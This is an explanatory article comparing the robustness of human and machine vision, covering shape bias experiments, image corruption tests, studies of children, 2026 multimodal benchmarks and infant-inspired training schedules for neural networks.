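The networks in the face experiments mostly learned from clear, well-framed photographs, and researchers tested them on similar pictures. People can also recognize a friend's face in fog or a politician in a caricature. The gap in robustness between people and networks has shrunk a great deal since 2018, which weakens the long-standing argument that human vision must have something networks lack, perhaps a built-in prior. On damaged photographs of everyday objects, the best networks have matched people since 2021. People still seem to need far fewer pictures to reach that level, and the models of 2026 still misread some simple images that most people read correctly.

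### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which an object's shape and texture point to different categories. In one, they used a neural network to give a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin. People still see a cat. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave the original photograph a 71% chance of being a tabby cat and a close-up of elephant skin an 81% chance of being an Indian elephant. It gave the combined picture a 64% chance of being an Indian elephant, and ranked indri (a kind of lemur) and black swan next.

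Shape bias summarizes many such decisions. If n_s answers match the shape's category and n_t match the texture's, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Answers that match neither category don't count. Someone who chooses the shape category 60 times, the texture category 20 times and neither 20 times has a shape bias of 60/80, or 75%. In the 2018 experiment, people scored 95.9% and the ResNet-50 scored 22.1%.

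The network's preference for texture came largely from its training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The same architecture trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. It also handled almost every kind of image distortion better, though not blur.

Later work has weakened the claim that standard networks rely mainly on texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. The researchers also asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the 2018 pictures. Agreement between people was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29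 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People are unlikely to choose a texture they don't recognize, so the pictures may explain part of the human preference for shape.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time instead of using conflicting cues. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. When they cut each picture into a fine grid of tiles and shuffled the tiles, which destroys small contours and parts, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. They conclude that these networks depend mostly on local shape. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62% on the shuffled pictures, so much of the weakness came from training rather than the architecture.

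### Larger training sets closed most of the gap

Image corruption tests measure how fast accuracy falls as photographs are increasingly damaged. They avoid the question of which cue a viewer prefers. The standard set, ImageNet-C, covers noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, as *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) describes. The damage doesn't change the right answer, and a network that has never trained on such damage is working out of distribution.

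*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 90 people with 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures. Twelve sets used damage such as noise or blur at varying strengths, and the others included sketches and silhouettes. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern that cut short further processing, and then chose among 16 categories.

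The best networks matched or beat people on most of the test sets. The largest gains came from training on more images. Standard ImageNet training uses about 1.3 million, while the more robust networks learned from 14 million to 940 million. Changing the architecture helped less, and learning without labels made little difference by itself. The people saw each image only briefly, so the results don't show that networks would beat someone who could study a blurred photograph for a minute.

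Several networks in the same experiments had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny pixel changes designed to mislead it. The more of this training a network had, the higher its shape bias and the worse it handled random damage. Rotating pictures by 90 degrees cut these networks' accuracy by 50%. A strong preference for shape therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, even though the two rose together in the 2018 experiment.

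Networks also made mistakes on different pictures than people did. The researchers measured this with error consistency, which compares how often two viewers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. Two viewers who are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of pictures even if their errors were unrelated (0.95² + 0.05²). Error consistency is the agreement beyond that level, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond it. It is 1 if the two viewers fail on exactly the same pictures and about 0 if their failures are unrelated. Larger training sets often brought networks closer to people on this measure, but a clear gap remained.

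### Children from four to fifteen

If human robustness came from the amount of visual experience, as it seemed to in networks, young children should be much less robust than adults. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann tested this in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022; journal version 2023) with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. The children saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and pointed to one of 16 icons. The experimenters explained the distortions in the pictures by saying that somebody had spilled salt and pepper on them or left them out in the rain.

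One group of participants saw salt-and-pepper noise, which turned up to 35% of a picture's pixels black or white at random. Another group saw eidolon distortions, which make a picture look smeared. The youngest children, aged four to six, made more mistakes than adults even with undamaged pictures. They recognized only 36% of clocks, for example, while adults recognized 97%. But relative to their own results on undamaged pictures, the children's accuracy fell about as much as adults' did under noise and only slightly more under eidolon distortion. They also recognized damaged pictures better than networks trained on ImageNet alone.

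A third group saw the pictures with conflicting shapes and textures. The table compares their shape bias with that of four networks and gives a rough count of the pictures each had seen. Networks train on the same pictures many times, so their counts include repeats.

| Viewer | Pictures seen, in millions | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Children of 4 to 6 | 11 to 85 | 88% |
| Children of 13 to 15 | 32 to 259 | 93% |
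| Adults | 84 to 675 | 97% |
| VGG-19, trained on 1.3 million pictures | 95 | 8% |
| ResNeXt, trained on 1.3 million pictures | 115 | 26% |
| BiT-M, trained on 14 million pictures | 420 | 57% |
| SWSL, trained on 940 million pictures | 978 | 56% |

People of different ages also tended to fail on the same noisy images. Their average error consistency was 0.36, compared with 0.13 between people and networks.

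Two features of the design favoured the human viewers. Huber and colleagues used only photographs that at least two adults had recognized in earlier experiments, which excluded pictures that networks find easy and adults find hard. The children also answered by pointing to icons, and Burgert and colleagues argue that such icons, which show an object's outline, encourage people to classify by shape. This problem is hard to avoid with four-year-olds, who can't choose from a list of written names.

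### How much looking does robustness take?

Huber and colleagues estimated the children's visual experience from how long they had been awake and how often they moved their eyes. A five-year-old has been awake for about 99 million seconds and, at about 2.56 fixations a second, has made about 254 million fixations. But successive fixations often land on much the same scene. Counting only every third fixation as a new image gives 85 million images, and counting only every twenty-fourth gives 11 million.

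By the higher counts, the two networks trained on ImageNet alone had trained on about as many pictures as a five-year-old has seen, and they were 15% to 30% less robust. The networks that matched people had usually trained on far more. The exception is BiT-M, which trained on 14 million different pictures, about as many as a child of six or seven has seen by the lower count, and was about as robust as a child of that age. However, BiT-M went over its pictures thirty times, so if repeats are counted, it trained on far more than the child had seen. The claim that people learn from less data therefore depends partly on how the pictures are counted, although most methods support it.

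Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, tested 128 children aged three to five on drawn outlines of objects, shown for between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds. Some outlines were complete, some had distorted lines and some had missing pieces. Four- and five-year-olds did better than chance in every condition and at every speed. Three-year-olds did so at every speed with complete outlines, but only at some speeds with distorted or incomplete ones. The neural networks rarely matched the older children. Networks with feedback connections, which let later stages influence earlier ones, generally did better than those without. Networks trained on repainted pictures did better than those trained on ordinary photographs.

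The same group published a journal article in 2025. According to Temple University (2025), where Ayzenberg works, the only models that outperformed the children had more visual experience than a person could ever have. Some of the children's advantage may come from practice with drawings, because preschoolers have probably seen many line drawings in picture books, while most vision networks learn mainly from photographs.

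These experiments are good evidence that people don't become robust simply by seeing more examples, but they can't show that robustness is built in, because even a three-year-old has had tens of millions of waking seconds to learn. Huber and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why children learn so efficiently. The children's experience may be better than a set of photographs because it is continuous and comes with touch and sound. They may produce extra training data by recombining memories in sleep and imagination. Or they may have useful inductive biases from evolution, which is the only one of the three explanations that requires a prior about objects.

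### Where people do badly

Human face recognition is robust mainly for familiar people. In 1999 Bruce and colleagues showed volunteers a video still of a stranger beside ten photographs. The volunteers picked out the right person only about 70% of the time, even though the faces were clear and unobstructed. In 2011 Jenkins and colleagues gave British volunteers 40 photographs of two Dutch celebrities and asked them to sort the pictures by person. The typical volunteer made seven or eight piles. Dutch volunteers, who knew the celebrities, nearly always made two.

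People evidently learn how one person's face varies but don't apply that knowledge well to strangers. The other-race effect makes many unfamiliar faces even harder to recognize. Machines have been better at recognizing strangers for some time. In 2018 Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found that the best of four face-recognition networks did about as well as professional facial examiners at judging whether two photographs showed the same person.

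People also have trouble with some pictures of objects. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* describes four- and five-year-olds looking at two-tone images, which reduce a photograph to patches of black and white. The children often found the right parts when clear outlines marked them. When the outlines were broken, many pointed to the wrong place, such as a hat-like shape that wasn't the hat.

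Adults can fail just as abruptly. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) recounts an experiment in which Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped or coarsened photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of correct answers fell by an average of 0.71 for people and 0.14 for algorithms, which seemed to show that human vision depends on features that machines don't use. But when other researchers chose the crops according to where a network failed, the network's accuracy fell by a moderately large amount and people's fell only slightly. Choosing pictures by where one viewer fails makes that viewer look more fragile, which matters for interpreting the 2026 tests.

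### The models of 2026

The most capable vision systems are now multimodal models, which can answer questions about a picture in words. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google researchers in November, collects 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions, and 58% of the questions include an image. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

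The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right when given four tries at each of the four versions in a family. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If each try had the same independent chance of failing, it would get all sixteen answers right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better than that because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions, which it got wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from answers that changed between tries. When one of the better models had trouble with a family, it usually failed on only one of the four versions, so a small change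 to the picture or the wording was enough to make it fail.

Perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). More reasoning time did little to reduce these errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, its consistency score rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on vision questions. This suggests the missing information never gets from the image into the reasoning.

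None of this shows that people are more reliable. Four people answered each original question once, without tools. On the questions that stayed in the test, they were right 90.8% of the time, lower than the best models' single-try scores. Nobody tested people on the variations or on repeated tries. A person with that accuracy who made unrelated errors would get sixteen in a row right only about 21% of the time.

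The results also overstate how often models fail on ordinary pictures, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it at least once and at least three of the four people had solved it. The order of difficulty is more informative, since people were most accurate on the vision questions and least accurate on the mathematical ones, and the reverse was true of models.

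Other tests from 2026 found weaknesses in the same area. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested six models on 85 problems that require looking around an image repeatedly, such as counting separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. Newer models have since replaced all six. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) found consistent weaknesses in current models, using 2,876 short questions designed so that a model can't answer them from the text or general knowledge alone.

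These tests use undamaged pictures, so they measure something different from the older corruption tests. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested multimodal models on pictures with 14 kinds of corruption. It found that accuracy and robustness were only weakly related, so a model that does better on clean pictures won't necessarily hold up better on damaged ones.

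### Equal on the test, different outside it

We would expect a weak link between accuracy and robustness if the training data fit more than one rule. Suppose every cat in a collection of photographs has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur. A network that recognizes cats by outline and one that recognizes them by fur will get the same score on new photographs from that collection, but they will classify an image of a cat with an elephant's skin differently.

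D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data. They trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random starting point. The resulting models scored nearly the same on the ordinary test but varied much more on corrupted images. They found similar variation in other areas, including a system that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina, where the models differed most on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

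An ordinary test set can't reveal these differences, because it comes from the same source as the training data. The system's behavior out of distribution then depends on whatever led training to one of the equally good rules rather than another, including the architecture and the random initial weights. Engineers can choose among these rules with another test that imitates the new conditions, but only if they know what those conditions will be.

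In the 2018 experiment, Geirhos and colleagues also trained one ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet pictures and another on both ordinary and repainted ones, followed by a final round on the ordinary ones. The first classified 76.1% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, and the second 76.7%. When used to locate objects in a different collection of photographs, they scored 70.7 and 75.1. The training data differed this time, so the example shows only that models with nearly equal test scores can perform differently elsewhere.

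Different models also tend to fail on the same inputs, which underspecification alone would not predict. In 2021 even very different networks tended to misclassify the same pictures, though the five that Huber and colleagues compared agreed much less. For one family of spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models came from three companies, which probably use similar architectures and similar pictures from the internet. If so, consulting several models would protect less against errors on unfamiliar inputs than one might hope.

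### More data or more structure?

Researchers disagree about how to give a machine better biases. In the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that researchers mostly shouldn't try to do this. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, programs containing human knowledge made early progress, but more general methods that could use ever more computing power for search and learning overtook them.

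The 2021 results fit Sutton's view. Adding training pictures improved robustness more than improving the architecture did. A vision transformer, a type of network with fewer built-in assumptions about images than a CNN, exceeded people's average accuracy on the 17 sets after training on 14 million pictures. Recent models are also improving fast. Between versions 5.1 and 5.2, the consistency score of Anthropic's Claude Fable on the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam* rose from 30.5% to 62.4%. This is weaker evidence for scale than the 2021 comparison because the cause could be more data, different training or both.

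The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued the opposite, also in 2019. Many animals are competent soon after birth, before they could have learned much, so evolution must have supplied a good deal of their brains' structure. But the genome is too small to list the brain's connections. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a full list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters of two bits each, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits, around 600,000 times too few.

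Genes must therefore specify rules for wiring a brain instead of the finished wiring. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suggests it may help animals generalize, because a short rule has to serve many situations. Filter sharing in a CNN is one such rule, since the same description covers every position in the image. Zador's argument implies a limit on how much detail evolution can supply, but it doesn't show which abilities are innate. A crude face template would easily fit in the genome, because three dark blobs on a light oval take very little information to describe.

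The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Sutton is advising engineers, who can expect more data and computing power every year, while Zador is explaining animals, which have to cope after a short childhood. They do disagree about whether engineers should copy innate structure. The evidence from children supports Zador on this only if a child and a network start from the same point. Evolution is a slow, general search that used an enormous amount of experience. If a network's training has to replace both evolution and childhood, it isn't surprising that the network needs more pictures than a child.

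A cleaner comparison would train a network on roughly what a child sees and measure how robust it becomes. Huber and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that the learning methods of the time would need millions of years of natural visual experience to match people at recognizing objects. That estimate extrapolates far from small experiments and assumes that the learning methods stay the same.

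## Does infant-like training make networks more robust?

To learn from roughly what a child sees, a network would need images that match the child's eyesight as well as the child's surroundings. Newborns see a blurred, faint and almost colourless world, and their vision takes years to sharpen. Engineers usually train networks on clear, full-colour photographs from the start. Since 2018 several groups have instead degraded the images early in training, and most report more robust networks. It is much less clear whether the gain comes from seeing poor images first, as infants do, or from seeing them at any point in training.

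The idea came from cataract patients. People treated for congenital cataracts have trouble judging the layout of a face, and the usual explanation is that they missed a critical period for learning about faces. In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018) proposed instead that these patients missed the blurry vision of early infancy. Their eyes have had years to grow, so they see fairly sharply as soon as surgeons remove the clouded lens, and the brain can recognize faces from small details. A blurred image lacks those details, so the brain has to combine information from a large area, and it may keep doing so once vision sharpens. On this early-degradation hypothesis, a newborn's poor eyesight is an inductive bias that comes from the sensors and isn't specific to faces.

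### Blurred faces first

Vogelsang and colleagues tested the idea by training CNNs to recognize people. According to the National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018), one network was trained on blurred photographs followed by sharp ones, a second on the reverse order, and a third on only sharp ones. The units' receptive fields, the parts of the image that affect each unit's response, grew whenever a network was trained on blurred photographs and stayed large when sharp ones followed. The network that started with blurred photographs generalized best across a range of resolutions.

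Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, reproduced the experiment's results but objected to the scoring. The network trained only on sharp photographs did better on sharp test pictures. The blur-first network did better only when the score also included blurred test pictures, and only that network had trained on blurred pictures. They therefore trained another network on a mix of blurred and sharp photographs from the start, and it did better than the blur-first network at every level of blur.

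Next they trained one network on blurred photographs for 250 rounds, then gave it and a second network the same 500 rounds of mixed training. The extra training made the first network worse. They also tested whether large receptive fields help with other tasks, by using each network's features to recognize new faces, indoor scenes and flowers. The features of the network trained only on sharp photographs worked better for all three. With weaker blur, the difference on new faces shrank but did not reverse.

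These experiments show that the 2018 simulation doesn't support the hypothesis, but they imitate infancy only crudely. The blur was heavy, stayed constant for 250 rounds and then stopped abruptly, whereas an infant's sight improves gradually. In *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence of blurry to clear images*, Jang and Tong (2021) reduced the blur step by step. Networks trained this way on faces stayed robust to blur, but networks trained on objects did not. Perhaps the coarse layout of a face is enough to tell people apart, while fine texture helps in telling many objects apart, so a network trained on objects replaces its early features.

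Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) had more success with objects. In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, gradually decreasing blur helped their network learn everyday categories. They also cite a study by Lev Kiar Avberšek and colleagues in which the benefits of early blur lasted only if some blurred images stayed in the training set.

### The developmental visual diet

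Newborn vision has limitations besides blur. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected decades of measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and fitted smooth curves to them. They used the curves to degrade every training image according to a simulated age. This training schedule, a developmental visual diet, starts with degraded images and gradually makes them clearer.

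The first step is blur. Eye charts express sharpness as a fraction, so someone with 20/600 vision must stand 20 feet from something that a person with normal sight can make out at 600 feet. For an image w pixels wide and a sharpness of x, the width of the blur in pixels is

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100 × x)

The constants come from earlier work that matched 20/600 vision to a blur of 4 pixels in an image 100 pixels wide. For a standard 224-pixel image, the formula reduces to σ = 0.299 / x. A newborn's 20/600 vision gives a σ of about 9.0 pixels, which spreads each point across roughly a sixth of the image's width. At 20/100, σ is 1.5 pixels, and at 20/20 it is 0.3, which barely changes the image.

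The second step removes faint patterns. The program breaks the image into striped patterns of different widths and directions, as in the newborn experiments on amplitude, and deletes every pattern whose power falls below a threshold:

T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the power of the strongest pattern in the image, t is the simulated age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to the adult value of 1. β sets how strict the threshold is at birth, and λ sets how soon the threshold starts to fall faster. In the researchers' balanced version, β is 0.0001 and λ is 150. If C is near 0 at birth, the program deletes every pattern with less than 0.0001 of the strongest pattern's power. When C reaches 0.6, the threshold falls to 0.00004 of that power, as long as the simulated age is below 150 months. At full adult sensitivity the threshold is zero, so the program deletes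 nothing.

The third step mixes the image with a grey copy of itself. A simulated newborn gets only the grey copy, and the share of colour then rises with age.

Another setting determines how many months of simulated life pass in each epoch, or full pass through the training images. At four, two or one months per epoch, reaching age 25 takes 75, 150 or all 300 epochs of training. With fewer months per epoch, degraded images make up more of the training.

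### What the diet changed

Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. With ordinary training, the network had a shape bias of 0.34 and classified 63.0% of new pictures correctly. With infant-like training that simulated the fastest development, its shape bias rose to 0.70 and its accuracy to 65.0%. The balanced version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The version with the slowest development reached 0.90, within the human range, but lost more accuracy. Infant-like training also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including transformers, and in networks that learned without labels.

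These scores come from pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, and a network can do well on them without processing whole shapes. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested networks on 6,874 pictures in which elements of a scene, such as a forest or a bazaar, form the outline of a cat or a guitar. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training identified the hidden shape 8.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for the slowest-growing version of the diet network. A network trained on repainted photographs, the remedy from the 2018 texture experiments, identified it only 14.3% of the time despite its high shape bias.

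The balanced network was also more robust to damaged pictures. The researchers damaged test pictures in 16 ways, at five strengths each. At high strengths, the balanced network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate with problems such as missing pixels. As objects and faces became more blurred, its accuracy roughly followed that of 20 human volunteers.

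The results for the separate steps fit poorly with the early-degradation hypothesis in its original form. With all three steps, the balanced network had a shape bias of 0.85 in this comparison. With the contrast step alone it had 0.73. With blur alone it had only 0.41, barely above ordinary training, and adding colour to blur gave 0.44. Most of the effect that Vogelsang and colleagues attributed to blur came from the contrast step, which deletes faint patterns. Each figure comes from a single trained network, but the gap of about 0.3 between contrast alone and blur alone is unlikely to be due to the random starting point.

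Lu and colleagues explain the result by noting that the strong patterns in a photograph carry the outlines of things, while the weak ones mostly carry texture. Fine patterns in photographs are usually weak, so the contrast step removes much of what blur would. But it spares strong edges, which blur softens, and this may be why networks learn shape better from the contrast step than from blur.

### How demanding were the comparisons?

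The diet network had a higher shape bias than every other model that Lu and colleagues tested, and on the hidden shapes it beat GPT-4o (15.2%), Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.2%) and Llama 4 Scout (12.5%). Those three models were current in the first half of 2025 and are now several generations old, so the ranking can't be extended to the models of late 2026. The instructions also put the three at a disadvantage. The researchers told each one to act as a classifier and pick one of 1,000 ImageNet labels, without mentioning a hidden shape. For a picture of a forest arranged to look like a cat, a label that fits the scenery is a reasonable answer. The comparison with ordinary networks is fairer because, like the diet network, they had only their 1,000 categories to go on.

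The diet also helped against adversarial attacks. Under the strongest setting of one standard attack, projected gradient descent, the ordinary network was right 11% of the time and the diet network 39%. Under a simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method, the figures were 17% and 40%.

These attacks were extremely weak. They could change each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a quarter of one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. One of the adversarially trained networks in the same comparison had trained against changes nearly 16 times as large. Accuracy of 39% under such weak attacks is an improvement on ordinary training, but not a defence against a serious attacker.

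Adversarially trained networks resisted the calculated attacks well. The diet network did better against what Lu and colleagues call black-box attacks, which were random noise rather than images designed to fool the network. It was about twice as accurate under impulse noise, and its training took 4.62 times less computing time. Adversarially trained networks were already known to cope badly with random damage, so the two kinds of training seem to solve different problems.

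Tuning is another reason for caution. The curves for sharpness, contrast and colour come from human data, but the strictness of the contrast threshold and the speed of simulated growth do not. Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings on a smaller image collection, then picked three versions that balanced shape bias and accuracy differently, so the high shape bias is partly a result of this selection. The gains persisted when they used the same settings on larger collections and other architectures without further tuning. The results on damaged pictures are more persuasive because the researchers didn't choose the settings to improve them.

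### Learning without labels

Infants learn to see without category labels, and so do self-supervised networks. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on CATDiet, a visual diet that combines three elements over 30 epochs. Colour rises from about a quarter of its normal strength to full strength, and blur falls from a σ of 4 pixels to none. For temporal continuity, the network sees videos that circle around an object and is trained to represent neighbouring frames similarly. Infants get the same signal when they watch an object turn, because the object stays the same while its image changes.

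The researchers measured robustness as corruption error, which is a network's error on damaged pictures as a percentage of AlexNet's error on the same pictures, so lower is better. A ResNet trained on videos of ten kinds of object had a corruption error of 84.8 with colour alone, 86.9 with blur alone, 86.2 with continuity alone and 72.0 with all three. The error was 87.3 with the colour stages in random order, 94.1 with the stages reversed and 90.8 with full colour throughout.

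CombDiet uses those 30 epochs as a warm-up, then trains for 70 more on ordinary training images while keeping the reward for continuity. Cai and colleagues trained it on about 35,000 frames from a head-mounted camera worn by one child between 6 and 32 months old. The table compares it with standard self-supervised training and with a version that had its warm-up images in random order. All three networks are ResNets trained with SimCLR.

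| Test | CombDiet | Shuffled warm-up | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in the child's video (accuracy, %) | 63.0 | 56.3 | 54.9 |
| The same, damaged (corruption error) | 77.1 | 86.4 | 85.7 |
| Naming objects in ImageNet photographs (accuracy, %) | 74.6 | 72.4 | 75.2 |
| The same, damaged (corruption error) | 64.8 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| Naming black silhouettes (accuracy, %) | 41.1 | 51.1 | 54.4 |
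| Judging which of two things is closer (accuracy, %) | 68.6 | 61.8 | 63.9 |

CombDiet clearly helped with damaged pictures, including photographs from a source the network had never trained on, but made no real difference with undamaged ImageNet photographs. It did worst on silhouettes, where only shape is available and guessing among the three categories would give 33%. Cai and colleagues describe their networks as having strong shape biases, but while the other three designs' silhouette scores improve or hold steady, CombDiet's clearly does not. Their measure of shape bias also uses only three categories and a different formula from the usual one, so it shouldn't be compared with the 0.90 of Lu's network.

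The advantage varies with the design and the videos. When Cai and colleagues trained on videos of 50 kinds of object, a ResNet trained with DINO, a different self-supervised method, had nearly the same corruption error with CombDiet (76.2) as with standard training (76.6). Its accuracy on uncorrupted images was lower with CombDiet (80.1%) than with standard training (85.0%).

Two other differences between the networks make it harder to attribute the gains to the diet. In the SimCLR experiments, the researchers changed the diet together with temperature, a setting that controls how strongly training pushes similar-looking pictures apart. The DINO networks kept a fixed temperature and several still gained, so temperature can't be the whole explanation. Standard training also lacked the reward for continuity, which has a large effect. Accuracy fell from 83.0% to 70.6% when Cai and colleagues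 replaced neighbouring video frames with artificially warped copies of a single frame. Nearly all visual experience is continuous, at any age, so the benefit of continuity doesn't depend on an immature eye.

### Poor images first, or poor images at any time?

Data augmentation is an old engineering technique of adding altered copies of pictures to a training set. If infant-like training diets work only because they contain blurred and faded pictures, they are well-chosen augmentation, and their resemblance to infancy doesn't matter. Training on the same images in a different order would test this.

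Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages during training. The shuffled network still learned, but from a simulated age of about 20 months onward its shape bias was markedly lower than that of the network trained in the natural order, averaged over three runs of each. This is the best evidence that order matters, but it concerns shape bias, not accuracy on damaged pictures.

Cai's shuffled networks also did worse than the ordered ones, sometimes by a suspiciously large margin. With the 50 kinds of object, one shuffled transformer named only 16.8% of undamaged objects correctly, while the ordered and standard versions both named about 80%. A gap that large looks more like a training failure than an effect of seeing blurred pictures in the wrong order.

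*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (Raj and Gandhi, 2025) compared an infant-like training schedule with ordinary augmentation. A ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10, which contains tiny photographs in ten categories, with 13 epochs of strong blur, 27 of weaker blur and 160 of mostly sharp images. The schedule lowered the average error on damaged pictures from 25.0% to 18.8% but raised the error on undamaged ones from 5.2% to 6.9%. The tradeoff was worse on larger photographs, where a ResNet-50 gained about 3 points of accuracy on damaged pictures and lost 5 on undamaged ones.

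In a separate comparison, their schedule had an error of 17.58% on damaged pictures. A network that saw blurred images 20% of the time throughout training, in no order, had an error of 18.02%, and it made slightly fewer mistakes on undamaged pictures. The schedule's advantage on damaged pictures was therefore less than half a point, and even that could come from the amount of blur instead of its order, because the schedule repeats earlier levels to stop the network from forgetting them. It blurs every image in the first 40 epochs and 20% of images in the last 160. In total, 36% of its training images are blurred, nearly twice the share in the comparison network.

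The network forgot what it had learned from blurred images when they were not repeated later in training. A version that went straight from strong blur to sharp images had an error of 23.5% on damaged images and 20.2% on undamaged ones. This agrees with the study that Jinsi and colleagues cite. Raj and Gandhi also tried the reverse order, from sharp to blurred, which did far worse, with an error of 36.0%. But that schedule spent 160 of its 200 epochs on the strongest blur, so it changed the amount of blur as well as the order.

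Other researchers get similar benefits without a developmental order. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (2024), Jang and Tong gave each training picture one of five levels of blur at random. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* reports that training on varied levels of blur, including strong blur, made a network more robust, more likely to classify by shape, and more similar to the visual cortex of macaques. It describes the gains in shape bias from training on blurry pictures before sharp ones as more modest.

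In a May 2026 conference abstract, *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong compared networks trained on several kinds of damaged images. Volunteers watched pictures emerge from extreme blur or noise until they could name the object, and the researchers found the equivalent point for networks. Training on blur gave the broadest gains, because it also helped with noise. Strong damage worked better than mild damage, and every network trained on damaged pictures matched the human results more closely than those trained on ordinary ones. The researchers conclude that access to strongly degraded images may be important for robust vision, but nothing in their abstract attributes the benefit to when in training the networks see those images.

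Adults see blur all their lives. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, point out that anything out of focus or away from the centre of gaze looks blurred, even to people with good eyesight. A network trained throughout on a mixture of sharp and blurred images may therefore model human experience better than one trained on blurred images only at the start.

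Starting with degraded images may still have practical value, because such a schedule combines well with other forms of augmentation. When Raj and Gandhi added theirs to RandAugment, the error on corrupted images fell from 18.8% to 14.6%. But most of the robustness seems to come from the degraded images themselves rather than their order.

### Training on what infants and chicks see

The diets change how images look but usually not what they show. Head-camera recordings instead capture an infant's surroundings as clearly as an adult would see them. In 2024, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on 200 hours of unlabeled video from a single child. Features learned by the best networks reached, on average, about 70% of the performance of a strong ImageNet-trained network on a range of tests. Training on video from two other children gave similar results. The networks had no built-in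 knowledge of objects or faces, so a child's ordinary surroundings contain enough structure for a general learner to discover useful categories.

Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues added language the same year. They trained a network on 61 hours of one child's video, together with the words spoken around the child. When the network had to pick which of four frames matched a word, it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With pictures of isolated objects on a white background, its accuracy was only about 35%. Two-year-olds have little trouble recognizing a ball they have never seen before, but the network learned the child's own ball much better than balls in general, which is another example of the out-of-distribution problem.

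These recordings cover only two hundred hours, less than three weeks of a toddler's waking time. They began when the child was six months old, after the period with the poorest eyesight and the most faces in view. In 2023 Saber Sheybani and colleagues looked at younger infants. They divided head-camera video by the age of the infants who recorded it and trained networks on the age groups in different orders. Networks that started with the youngest infants' video learned best, which the researchers attributed to the slowness and simplicity of what young infants see. Blur doesn't explain this advantage, since the videos were sharp.

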